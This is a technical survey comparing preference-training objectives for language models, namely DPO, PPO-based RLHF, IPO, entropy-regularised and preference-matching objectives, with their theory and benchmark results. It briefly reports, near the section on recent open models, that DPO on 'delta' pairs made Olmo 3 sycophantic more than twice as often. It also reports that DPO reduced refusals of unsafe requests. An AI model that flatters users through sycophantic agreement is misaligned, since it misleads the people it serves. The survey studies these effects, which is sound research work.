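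Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, using one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer No over Never lowered the probability of No from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and Yes was among the tokens that gained probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer Sure over Yes lowered Sure from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised tokens including No and Never. The shift was harmless in some cases. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer Yes over No lowered Yes from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability went to other spellings of yes. IPO gave similar results, so a finite target for the gap doesn't prevent displacement.

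For longer responses, the relevant quantities in the theory are the sums of the hidden vectors over each response's tokens, $H_+$ and $H_-$. The researchers score each pair by its centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES), $H_+\cdot H_- - \|H_+\|^2$, which has the same form as the overlap condition above. To test the score, they trained separately on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five score levels. The higher the score, the more probability the chosen responses lost. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the losses.

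In the most worrying experiment, the only goal of training was to make models refuse unsafe requests. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two answers per request, and an automatic judge labelled refusals as preferable. Both models already refused most of the time, so for over 70 per cent of requests both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose which one to prefer. After DPO on these pairs, Gemma's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

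Razin and colleagues compared three remedies:

- Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but keeping more brought the fall back.
- Adding a fine-tuning term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response stopped the fall but raised refusals less than filtering did.
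- Replacing the pairs with human-labelled responses from a varied set of models avoided the displacement altogether.

The first and third remedies change the data but not the DPO loss, which suggests that the choice of pairs matters more here than the loss function. Discarding 85 per cent of a dataset is wasteful, though, and the experiment covers two small models and one narrow task. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, where displacement may often be benign.

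### What PPO reaches

RLHF has the KL term that DPO lacks, but its usual algorithm, PPO, only approximates the RLHF objective. The policy writes responses in batches, and the algorithm subtracts $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ from each one's reward as an estimate of the penalty. A further network, the value network, predicts the final score from the text so far. Its predictions give each token $t$ an advantage $\hat A_t$, an estimate of how much better the response turned out than expected at that point. Write $\rho_t$ for the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The update then maximises

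$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20 per cent doesn't increase the objective any further until the next batch. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives another version that replaces the clipping with a penalty on the KL divergence between the policy before and after the update. That penalty limits the size of each step, whereas the KL term in the RLHF objective limits the total distance from the reference policy.

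Errors in the value network and small batches both move the trained policy away from the formula for $\pi^*$. Sampling can also miss rare responses. In the earlier example, the reference policy writes a terrible response once in a million attempts, and the RLHF optimum writes it 77 per cent of the time. A PPO run that samples 100,000 responses has about a 90 per cent chance of never writing it, unless training makes it more likely. Missing the response keeps the model from learning to write it, but PPO can miss a rare excellent response in the same way.

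In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) show how much PPO's results depend on implementation details. They trained Code Llama 34B on APPS, a set of programming problems, and measured the share of introductory problems it solved within five attempts. The model solved 38.6 per cent before PPO and 18.0 per cent after PPO with batches of 64. Rescaling the advantages within each batch brought the share back to 38.1 per cent, larger batches raised it to 42.3, and slowly updating the reference policy towards the current one raised it to 44.4.

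The last change also alters the objective. If a developer finds the optimum for one reference policy, makes that the new reference and optimises again, the result is

$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$$

so two rounds have the same optimum as one round with half the $\beta$. In the three-answer example, a second round at $\beta = 1$ would raise C from 0.343 to 0.660. A reference that trails behind the policy has a milder effect of the same kind. The best PPO recipe in this experiment was therefore not maximising the RLHF objective as written, and its success is only indirect evidence for that objective.

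### The comparisons of 2024

DPO did well on academic benchmarks at first, while the companies behind the best-known chatbots used PPO. Xu and colleagues compared PPO, DPO and iterative DPO on the same tasks. In iterative DPO, the current model writes new responses, a reward model or an automatic check labels them, and DPO runs again. They used Llama 2 7B for the dialogue tasks and Code Llama 34B for the programming tasks.

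| Test | Before | DPO on fixed pairs | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF dialogues, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| SafeRLHF, helpfulness relative to a public model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory problems solved | 38.6% | | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, problems solved | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

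GPT-4 compared the HH-RLHF answers directly and preferred PPO's in 42 per cent of cases and DPO's in 30 per cent.

The gap is largest on the programming tasks, but the two methods had different training signals there. PPO's reward was the result of running each program, whereas DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs. After one pass through the CodeContests pairs, the DPO model wrote many meaningless fragments and solved no problems. Displacement could cause this, but the pass rate alone can't confirm it. These tests are also weak evidence about learning from people, because an automatic check supplied the labels.

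On SafeRLHF, preparing the data mattered about as much as the algorithm. DPO gave 55.4 per cent safe responses when the reference model had been trained on unrelated examples. Fine-tuning the reference model on the dataset's safe responses first raised this to 71.8 per cent. Removing pairs of two unsafe responses raised it to 80.8 per cent, and removing pairs of two safe responses raised it to 95.8 per cent but made the responses much less helpful. PPO reached 99.5 per cent without any of these steps. The gains from removing both kinds of pair fit Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs of the same type cause the most displacement.

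Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) held more things constant in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained Tülu 2 13B with both methods on the same five datasets, most of them cut to 60,908 pairs, and averaged the scores on 11 public benchmarks. PPO scored higher on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It was 2.9 points ahead in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 behind in truthfulness. On these figures, the dataset matters far more than the choice between DPO and PPO, since the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 preference datasets. Replacing PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one added 0.6 points overall but 5 points on school mathematics problems.

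*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the cleanest comparison of online and offline sampling because it uses the same loss, IPO, for both. It trained small T5 models offline on a fixed dataset. In the online version, the policy wrote new pairs during training, and a preference model trained on that same dataset labelled them. An 11-billion-parameter model stood in for human raters, labelling the original data and judging the results. On all four datasets, online training won more comparisons at the same KL divergence and had a higher peak win rate, even though only the offline results came from a search over settings.

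Tang and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on them, which clearly helped on only one of the four datasets. Training on pairs written by the finished online policies barely helped either, even though those responses were much better than the originals. So neither wider coverage nor better responses alone explained the gap. Data close to what the starting policy would write did help.

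This gap is only partly due to training. IPO's optimum depends on the mix of responses in the comparisons, so the online and offline versions had different optimal policies.

In the same experiments, the dataset's winning responses became less likely in both the online and offline runs, though less steeply online. A policy that learns to write better answers than those in the dataset must make other responses less likely, and these can include the winning ones. Displacement therefore signals a problem only if worse responses replace them.

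### When a model's own responses help

Later work found that on-policy data, meaning pairs written by the model being trained, is not always better. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, ran DPO on three models and used one automatic labeller for all the pairs. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses.

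| Model | Before | After static pairs | After on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Zephyr did best when trained on static pairs first and its own pairs second, reaching 33.3 per cent. Sun and colleagues propose that alignment has an early stage that benefits from varied responses and a later one that benefits from good ones. In simpler terms, a weak model's own answers may include too few good ones to learn from. The stages are defined by which data worked better, so the labels alone explain little, but the researchers also offer a test of which stage a model has reached.

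Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that much of the benefit of iterative training comes from its separate preference model. They trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF pairs relabelled by a reward model, and used the same reward model to judge the results. From the same pairs, ordinary DPO reached an average win rate of 63.3 per cent, and iterative DPO reached 72.7 per cent after three rounds.

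They then trained a preference model on the fixed pairs and used its predicted probabilities to soften DPO's labels, without generating any new responses. The win rate was 68.0 per cent, which closes half the gap. In the gradient, the change replaces the 1 in $1-\sigma(g)$ with

$$q = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

where $\hat p$ is the preference model's probability that the chosen response is better and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the original label keeps. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\hat p$ at 0.9, $q$ is 0.95 and the push stops at a gap of 2.9. This gives a pair with a fixed winner a finite target. It doesn't stop displacement, because the update still depends only on the gap.

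Iterative training loses its advantage when the preference model is bad. With 30 per cent of the labels flipped at random, iterative DPO still had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, 54.4 per cent against 49.1. With 45 per cent flipped, its win rate fell to 11.3 per cent, against 37.6 for ordinary DPO.

### Preference training in recent open models

DPO and its online version remain common in open models, usually alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes DPO training on over 200,000 pairs and notes that DPO needs no external reward model. It lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier models trained with DPO. In *Thomson* (2026), two DPO stages come before reinforcement learning to give it a stronger starting point.

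Other developers put preference training last. For *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI ran online DPO after reinforcement learning to improve conversation, and removed the model's reasoning before a reward model scored the answers. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes online DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ for both its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. The larger model first went through DPO on fixed pairs, starting from its reinforcement learning checkpoint. Both models were then trained with a separate method to follow a written charter.

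These developers give mostly practical reasons, such as cost, a better starting point or a more polished style. In some cases the pairs no longer record anyone's preference. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents preference tuning as a way to improve reasoning beyond what imitation can achieve. It uses "delta learning", in which the difference in quality between two responses matters more than the quality of either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of its pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

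The argument from Bradley-Terry choices doesn't apply to the delta pairs, because the larger model's response is always preferred, so the loss has no finite minimum. Any consistent difference between the two models' writing also counts as a preference, whether or not it relates to quality. That may be why the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was sycophantic more than twice as often after DPO. Training on the delta pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone, and the sycophancy persisted through later reinforcement learning.

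*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a different problem with a similar dataset. Instella-MoE sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. DPO converged, but the model's benchmark accuracy fell, which did not happen when the same recipe was used on an ordinary network. The developers had set up mechanisms to spread tokens evenly across the sub-networks at much higher learning rates, and they fixed the problem by switching these off.

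### What the scores can settle

The objective is rarely the reason one method beats another in these experiments. RLHF and DPO share a population optimum under the Bradley-Terry model, so a PPO win shows that its training process got closer to a good policy from the data it had. The size of the difference also depends on how each method was tuned. Xu and colleagues' changes to PPO moved its APPS score by 26 points, more than the 10-point gap between PPO and iterative DPO in their final comparison.

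The judge is often the weak point in these comparisons. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, the model that labelled the training pairs also decided which answer won. This is a fair test of how well each method recovers a known set of preferences, but it can't reveal systematic rater error because it treats the judge's preferences as correct. Sun and colleagues used different models to label and to judge, but the two may have similar preferences. Llama's answers also became 29 per cent longer over two on-policy rounds. The length correction handles length bias, but other biases could remain. A high win rate supports the objective only if the goal is to win such comparisons, as some argue it is.

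Even a fair judge would mostly be assessing policies partway through training, rather than the policies that training would eventually reach. Tang and colleagues' win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the starting model, like the overoptimisation curves of Gao and colleagues. The best models were therefore ones that had stopped early, and their success is not evidence that the policy at the end of training would be good.

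Measures other than pairwise comparisons can reveal more. Counting sycophantic answers showed the change in Olmo 3, which a judge that favors agreement might have scored as an improvement.

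## Objectives derived from other starting points

Benchmark scores can't show that the RLHF objective is the right one, so some researchers derive an objective from an assumption about what people's choices reveal or what a good score must do. This answers the complaint that theorists mostly prove convergence to an optimum nobody has defended, but the case for the objective then depends on the assumption.

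### An ideal model behind the choices

*Beyond RLHF*, which made that complaint, begins by supposing that an ideal language model exists. Call it $\pi_{\text{ideal}}$, to keep it apart from the RLHF optimum $\pi^*$. Raters never see this model, but their choices depend on it:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}}{\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}+\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y'\mid x)^{\gamma}}$$

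The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly raters' choices depend on the ideal model's probabilities. If the ideal model gives one answer three times as often as another, raters pick the more likely answer 75 per cent of the time when $\gamma$ is 1, and 63 per cent of the time when $\gamma$ is 0.5.

This is the Bradley-Terry model with $\gamma\log\pi_{\text{ideal}}$ as the reward $r$. Equivalently, $\pi_{\text{ideal}}$ is proportional to $e^{r/\gamma}$, so learning the reward also means learning the ideal model. Three training objectives follow.

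The first, preference maximum likelihood, fits the policy straight to the recorded choices with the loss $-\log\sigma\big(\gamma\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\gamma\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$. It looks like DPO with the reference probabilities removed, and a separate KL penalty brings the reference policy back in. The second, preference distillation, trains a reward model $\hat r$ and then trains the policy until its implied choice probabilities match the reward model's. The third minimises the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the ideal model, and comes out very close to RLHF:

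$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ideal}}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y\mid x)\big] - H(\pi)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is there because a KL divergence contains the policy's own log-probability. Replace $\log\pi_{\text{ideal}}$ by $\hat r/\gamma$, drop the normalising constant, multiply by $\gamma$ and add the usual penalty, and the objective for each prompt is

$$\max_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] + \gamma H(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

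Its optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\,e^{\hat r/(\beta+\gamma)}$. When $\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary RLHF. When $\gamma > 0$, $\beta$ can shrink as data accumulate without the policy collapsing onto one answer. The table shows this for the three-answer example, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2.

| $\beta$ | RLHF optimum for A, B, C | Optimum with the entropy term, $\gamma = 1$ |
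|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.279, 0.379, 0.343 | 0.305, 0.356, 0.339 |
| 0.1 | under 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.9999 | 0.117, 0.272, 0.611 |
| Approaching 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 |

The entropy term avoids the dilemma over $\beta$ but introduces a new constant, $\gamma$. Comparisons depend on the ideal model only through $\gamma\log\pi_{\text{ideal}}$, so they can't separate $\gamma$ from the ideal model. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the ideal model gives C 51 per cent of the time if $\gamma$ is 2, 67 per cent if it is 1, 87 per cent if it is 0.5, and almost always if it is 0.1. Each of these ideal models, paired with its own $\gamma$, predicts exactly the same choices from raters. Whoever sets $\gamma$ therefore decides which model counts as ideal, which is the same kind of decision as setting $\beta$ in RLHF.

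### Should an ideal model follow preference strength?

*Beyond RLHF* defends its assumption by arguing that Bradley-Terry is conventional and that linking choices to an ideal model only makes explicit what existing methods already assume. The second point is a fair criticism of RLHF, but it gives no reason to believe that the link holds.

The drug-dose example shows how odd the link can be. If 60 per cent of raters pick the correct dose over the dangerous one, then at $\gamma = 1$ the "ideal" model gives the dangerous dose two times in five. A smaller $\gamma$ makes this rarer (under 2 per cent at $\gamma = 0.1$), but it also makes less popular answers rarer on every other prompt, including those where people want different things. How often a good assistant should give an answer depends on why raters split, which the assumption doesn't take into account.

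### The error bounds

For all three objectives, *Beyond RLHF* proves that the forward KL divergence from the ideal model to the trained one shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so twice the comparisons means half the error. For preference maximum likelihood and for distillation, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to constants,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ideal}}\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{C_\Pi}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

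and for the reverse KL objective

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ideal}}\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} + \frac{C_{\mathcal R}}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal R|$ count the policies and reward models that the networks can represent. The coefficients $C_\Pi$ and $C_{\mathcal R}$ measure coverage, meaning how much larger a model's error can be on the ideal model's responses than on the responses people compared.

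The theorems hold under these conditions:

- Raters follow the assumed choice model, and the developer knows $\gamma$.
- The policy network can represent the ideal model exactly, and both classes are finite.
- Under every policy in the class, each response's log-probability lies within some $R$ of the average over the responses in the data.
- $\beta$ is zero, so the reference policy plays no part.
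- For distillation and reverse KL, the policy network can also represent every distribution $e^{r/\gamma}$ that the reward model could imply.

The third condition hides a constant that grows roughly like $e^{8R}$. The log-probability ratios that Yang and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B-Instruct imply an $R$ of at least 23, which makes the constant larger than $10^{80}$. *Beyond RLHF* lists tightening this dependence on $R$ as future work. For now, the theorems describe how the error scales, but developers can't use them to estimate how many comparisons they need.

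### Does this explain why RLHF beats DPO?

The paper claims to give the first theoretical explanation for the common finding that RLHF outperforms DPO. The first bound multiplies the size of the policy class by its coverage coefficient, while in the reverse KL bound, coverage affects only the reward model's term. This makes sense because reverse KL training uses responses the policy generates, so the fixed pairs matter only for learning the reward. If reward models are simpler than policies, the reverse KL bound can be much smaller.

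But both are upper bounds, and the paper proves no lower bound for preference maximum likelihood, so the smaller bound doesn't show that this method does worse. The reverse KL proof also assumes the learner can match the reward-induced distribution perfectly on every training prompt, so the bound leaves out the difficulty of reinforcement learning. The last condition in the list is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that sampling from a reward-induced model is intractable in general, because the policy network has to be able to sample.

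### Results on summaries and chat

*Beyond RLHF* tested each objective against its nearest existing method. It compared distillation with REBEL, which fits the policy's log-ratios to differences in reward with a squared loss. The first test trained two Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. The table gives win rates in per cent, with the standard deviation over three random seeds.

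| Method | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3 ± 1.0 | 55.6 ± 0.5 |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 49.1 ± 1.4 | 59.0 ± 0.7 |
| REBEL | 71.0 ± 1.3 | 82.5 ± 0.9 |
| Preference distillation | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 83.9 ± 0.6 |
| RLHF | 72.0 ± 0.7 | 82.0 ± 0.9 |
| Reverse KL | 73.0 ± 0.9 | 84.0 ± 1.0 |

The new objective wins every pairing, but only the 3.4-point gap between DPO and preference maximum likelihood on the larger model is clearly larger than the spread between seeds. The entropy term improves on RLHF by 1 point on the small model, about one standard deviation, and by 2 points on the large one. The judge evaluated only about 600 summaries per model, so each win rate has a sampling error of up to 2 points, though some of that cancels when methods share the same prompts.

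The 25-point gap between the top two rows and the rest can't confirm the theory about RLHF and DPO, because the methods also differed in training data and sampling temperature. DPO and preference maximum likelihood made one pass over the fixed pairs and generated their summaries at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model's choices nearly deterministic. The other four trained on about a million generated summaries and used a temperature of 0.7. Distillation did as well as reverse KL despite its weaker bound, but in the experiments it also trained on the policy's own responses, which the theorem for fixed pairs doesn't cover.

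A second test trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, with AI judges on three chat benchmarks.

| Method | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.10 | 29.6% | 26.8% |
| DPO | 8.32 | 44.7% | 45.1% |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 8.30 | 53.2% | 46.5% |
| REBEL | 8.17 | 52.0% | 39.8% |
| Preference distillation | 8.18 | 54.5% | 41.9% |

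The paper reports these results without a measure of spread, so the gaps of 0.01 and 0.02 on MT-Bench and of about 2 points elsewhere are hard to interpret. The 8.5-point gain over DPO on AlpacaEval is too large to dismiss as easily. The test didn't include RLHF or the reverse KL objective, and preference maximum likelihood ran with its KL penalty set to zero, although the paper presents that penalty as the protection DPO lacks.

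The value of $\gamma$ also varied, although in theory it describes how raters choose and so should be the same throughout a dataset. On the TL;DR data it was 0.01 for preference maximum likelihood and for the entropy term, and 0.1 for distillation. At 0.01, the ideal model makes an answer that 60 per cent of raters prefer $1.5^{100}$, or about $4\times10^{17}$, times as likely as its rival. That is less absurd for long texts, whose probabilities differ by such factors anyway, but it shows that $\gamma$ was used as a tuning parameter and not as a description of how raters choose.

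### Matching the proportions in people's choices

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from fairness. A model that only maximises reward always gives the majority's answer, however slight the majority. They want the model to reproduce the split in preferences instead, because someone choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish for a restaurant menu needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. They call a policy preference matching if it gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$.

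The RLHF optimum generally fails this test even when the reward is perfect, because it contains the reference policy's probabilities as a factor. Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion and raters prefer tea to coffee by 7 to 3, but the reference policy suggests coffee nine times out of ten. At $\beta = 1$ the odds of coffee are $9 \times 3/7$, or 3.9, so the optimal policy suggests coffee 79 per cent of the time, whereas a policy that matched the raters' preferences would suggest it 30 per cent of the time. Replacing the KL divergence with another from the same family leaves the reference probabilities in the formula.

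Xiao and colleagues then look for a penalty that does work. Write $R(\pi)$ for an unknown term added to each response's reward, so that the objective for one prompt is $\sum_i \pi_i\,(r_i + R(\pi_i))$. At the optimum the slopes are equal, which gives

$$r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i) = \text{a constant}$$

In a matching policy, $r_i$ equals $\log\pi_i$ plus a constant. Substituting this and noticing that $R + \pi R'$ is the derivative of $\pi R$ leaves

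$$\frac{d}{d\pi}\big(\pi R(\pi)\big) = -\log\pi + \text{a constant}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R(\pi) = -\log\pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The two constants don't affect which policy is best. $C_1$ adds the same amount to every policy's score, and $C_2/\pi$, once averaged, adds $C_2$ for each possible response. The remaining term, $-\log\pi$, averages to the entropy. A converse argument shows that this term is enough. The theorem therefore shows that entropy with a weight of exactly 1 is the only penalty of this form that matches preferences, assuming a policy that can take any form and perfect optimisation. It doesn't cover finite data. The objective is the one from *Beyond RLHF* with $\gamma = 1$ and no KL penalty.

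When Xiao and colleagues trained with it, the smaller of their two models, OPT-1.3B, wrote unreadable text. Its perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability it gave each token, was 2,344, against about 7 for ordinary RLHF. This is probably because nearly all of the roughly $10^{1000}$ possible 200-token responses are gibberish, and a matching policy gives each a probability proportional to $e^r$. For sensible answers to dominate, gibberish would need a reward about 2,300 lower. A reward model can't learn so large a gap from comparisons, since raters already pick the sensible answer 99.995 per cent of the time when the gap is 10. *Beyond RLHF* has the same problem when $\beta$ is zero, reduced by a factor of $\gamma$.

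Their repair brings the reference policy back. Responses whose reference probability is above a threshold $\alpha$ get the entropy term, and all others get the ordinary KL term. The optimum still matches preferences exactly within the first group. They measured mismatch as the KL divergence between the relative probabilities a model gave to two responses and the reward model's choice probabilities. With $\beta = 1$, the divergence for Llama-2-7B was 1.57 after the repaired method and 2.23 after ordinary RLHF, and for OPT-1.3B it was 0.68 and 1.16. At $\beta = 0.1$ the difference for Llama was smaller, 1.33 against 1.53. The repaired Llama model also wrote longer answers, averaging 254 tokens against 108 for RLHF, which may be a side effect of the entropy term, since each extra token gives a response more room to vary.

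Matching is the wrong target for a question with one correct answer, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. They require it only where the answer depends on opinion, but their objective does not distinguish those prompts from others. Matching is questionable even for opinions, because the formula applies to strings of text, and one opinion can be worded in many ways. Suppose raters favour coffee over tea by 7 to 3, and the model knows one way to suggest coffee and five equally good ways to suggest tea. The matching policy gives each tea wording 3/7 of the probability it gives coffee, so it suggests coffee only 32 per cent of the time.

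The formula also doesn't recover how many people hold each view, which anonymous comparisons can't determine. If half of a population ranks three colours red, blue, green and the other half ranks them in reverse, the matching policy chooses each colour with probability one third, although blue is nobody's first choice.

### A model of good answers

A different assumption gives DPO itself. Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *PIPA*, treat alignment as estimating the distribution of answers given that they are good. Imagine that each recorded pair contains one answer drawn from a distribution of good answers, $\pi$, and one drawn from a distribution of bad answers, which they assume to be $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $y_w$ is the good one is

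$$\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)+\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Maximising this probability over the data gives DPO with $\beta = 1$. The derivation needs no reward or penalty, but it justifies only that value of $\beta$, and it treats everything the starting model writes as a bad answer.

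One of the two methods in *PIPA* replaces this with the more natural assumption that the reference policy is a mixture of good and bad answers. If a tenth of the reference policy's answers are good, training can't make any answer more than ten times as likely, because an answer can't appear more times among the good answers than in the whole mixture. The tests used mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong and the label "good" has an obvious meaning. The label is less clear for requests for advice, where two answers may both be good and a comparison only shows which is better.

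### Any loss, any choice model

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from Leonard Savage's 1971 theory of proper losses and the theory of stochastic choice. A loss on a forecast is proper if its average is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. Squared error and DPO's logarithmic loss are both proper. The theory of stochastic choice includes the Bradley-Terry model as a special case.

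DPO combines three ingredients, and Zhou and colleagues generalise each:

- The KL penalty becomes any Bregman divergence, a family that also contains squared distance. Their reason is that training comes in rounds, so the policy at the end of one round should cost nothing as the starting point of the next.
- Bradley-Terry becomes $P(y \text{ beats } y') = F\big(u(y)-u(y')\big)$ for some increasing function $F$. They derive this from axioms on choices between lotteries. The axioms replace the condition that odds multiply with a weaker one about which preferences are stronger, and they let raters decline to choose.
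- The logistic loss on the gap becomes any increasing function $\psi$, convex or not.

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ still cancels. The framework covers variants of DPO that add a margin or correct for length, but not IPO's squared loss, which rises again beyond its target.

Their main theorem states that for any such $\psi$ and any such $F$, some proper loss connects the two. They conclude that designers of new losses "can completely forget the human choice part", which goes further than the theorem. Suppose raters choose with Gaussian noise, scaled so that they pick the better of two answers 90 per cent of the time when the true gap is 1.28. At that choice rate, DPO's loss on recorded winners is lowest at a gap of 2.20, whatever model the raters follow. Under the Gaussian model, a gap of 2.20 corresponds to a choice rate of 98.6 per cent instead of the true 90 per cent.

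The connecting proper loss exists, but it agrees with $\psi$ only when one of the two answers wins. When the other wins, the loss is a different function, which training on $\psi$ alone never uses. In the special case of DPO with Bradley-Terry raters, the two halves of the loss match, so unlimited data do recover the true reward gap. The choice of $F$ therefore still matters for learning the right reward, even if many losses will train a usable model.

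The framework justifies ways of estimating $u$ from choices, but it doesn't determine what the policy should do with $u$, because each penalty in the family gives a different optimum. In the three-answer example, a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ gives the answers probabilities of 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343, while a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\sum_y(\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^2$ with $\beta = 2$ gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The theory allows both penalties and infinitely many others.

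Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their experimental support is slight. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with three versions of a non-convex loss and compared each with the exponential loss. An AI judge preferred the non-convex versions 44.6, 54.5 and 53.0 per cent of the time, averaged over two runs.

### Win rate as the only faithful measure

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask first how to score a model, and only then how to train one. They want a score that uses nothing except comparison data, and they impose two requirements. If the prompt, the model's answer and the opponent's answer are all fixed, the score must be an increasing function $h$ of the probability that the model's answer wins. And if the prompts, the model or the opponent is a mixture, the score must be the matching weighted average. The second requirement extends the first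 from single answers to whole models, so only one form is possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\text{opponent}}\Big[h\big(P(y \text{ beats } y_0)\big)\Big]$$

When $h(p)=p$, this objective is the ordinary win rate. When $h$ is the log-odds and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, it is the average reward up to a constant. RLHF without its penalty therefore belongs to this family of objectives, and RLHF with the penalty is a regularised member.

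The proof is sound, but its conclusion is narrower than the paper's subtitle, *Everything should be understood through win rate*. It leaves both the function $h$ and the opponent unspecified, and the choice of $h$ can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose one model beats the opponent 80 per cent of the time on every prompt, while another wins 99 per cent of the time on half the prompts and 55 per cent on the other half. The first has the higher win rate, 80 per cent against 77, but the second has the higher average log-odds, 2.4 against 1.4. This is the old problem of strength of preference, which a comparison dataset can't resolve.

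Averaging over the model's answers also settles by definition whether variety has value of its own, which is the question that divides these approaches. The averaging requirement gives it none, whereas preference matching is meant to protect it. Suppose raters favour coffee over tea by 7 to 3, and an opponent suggests each half of the time. A model that always suggests coffee wins 60 per cent of comparisons, while one that matches the raters' preferences by suggesting coffee 70 per cent of the time wins 54 per cent.

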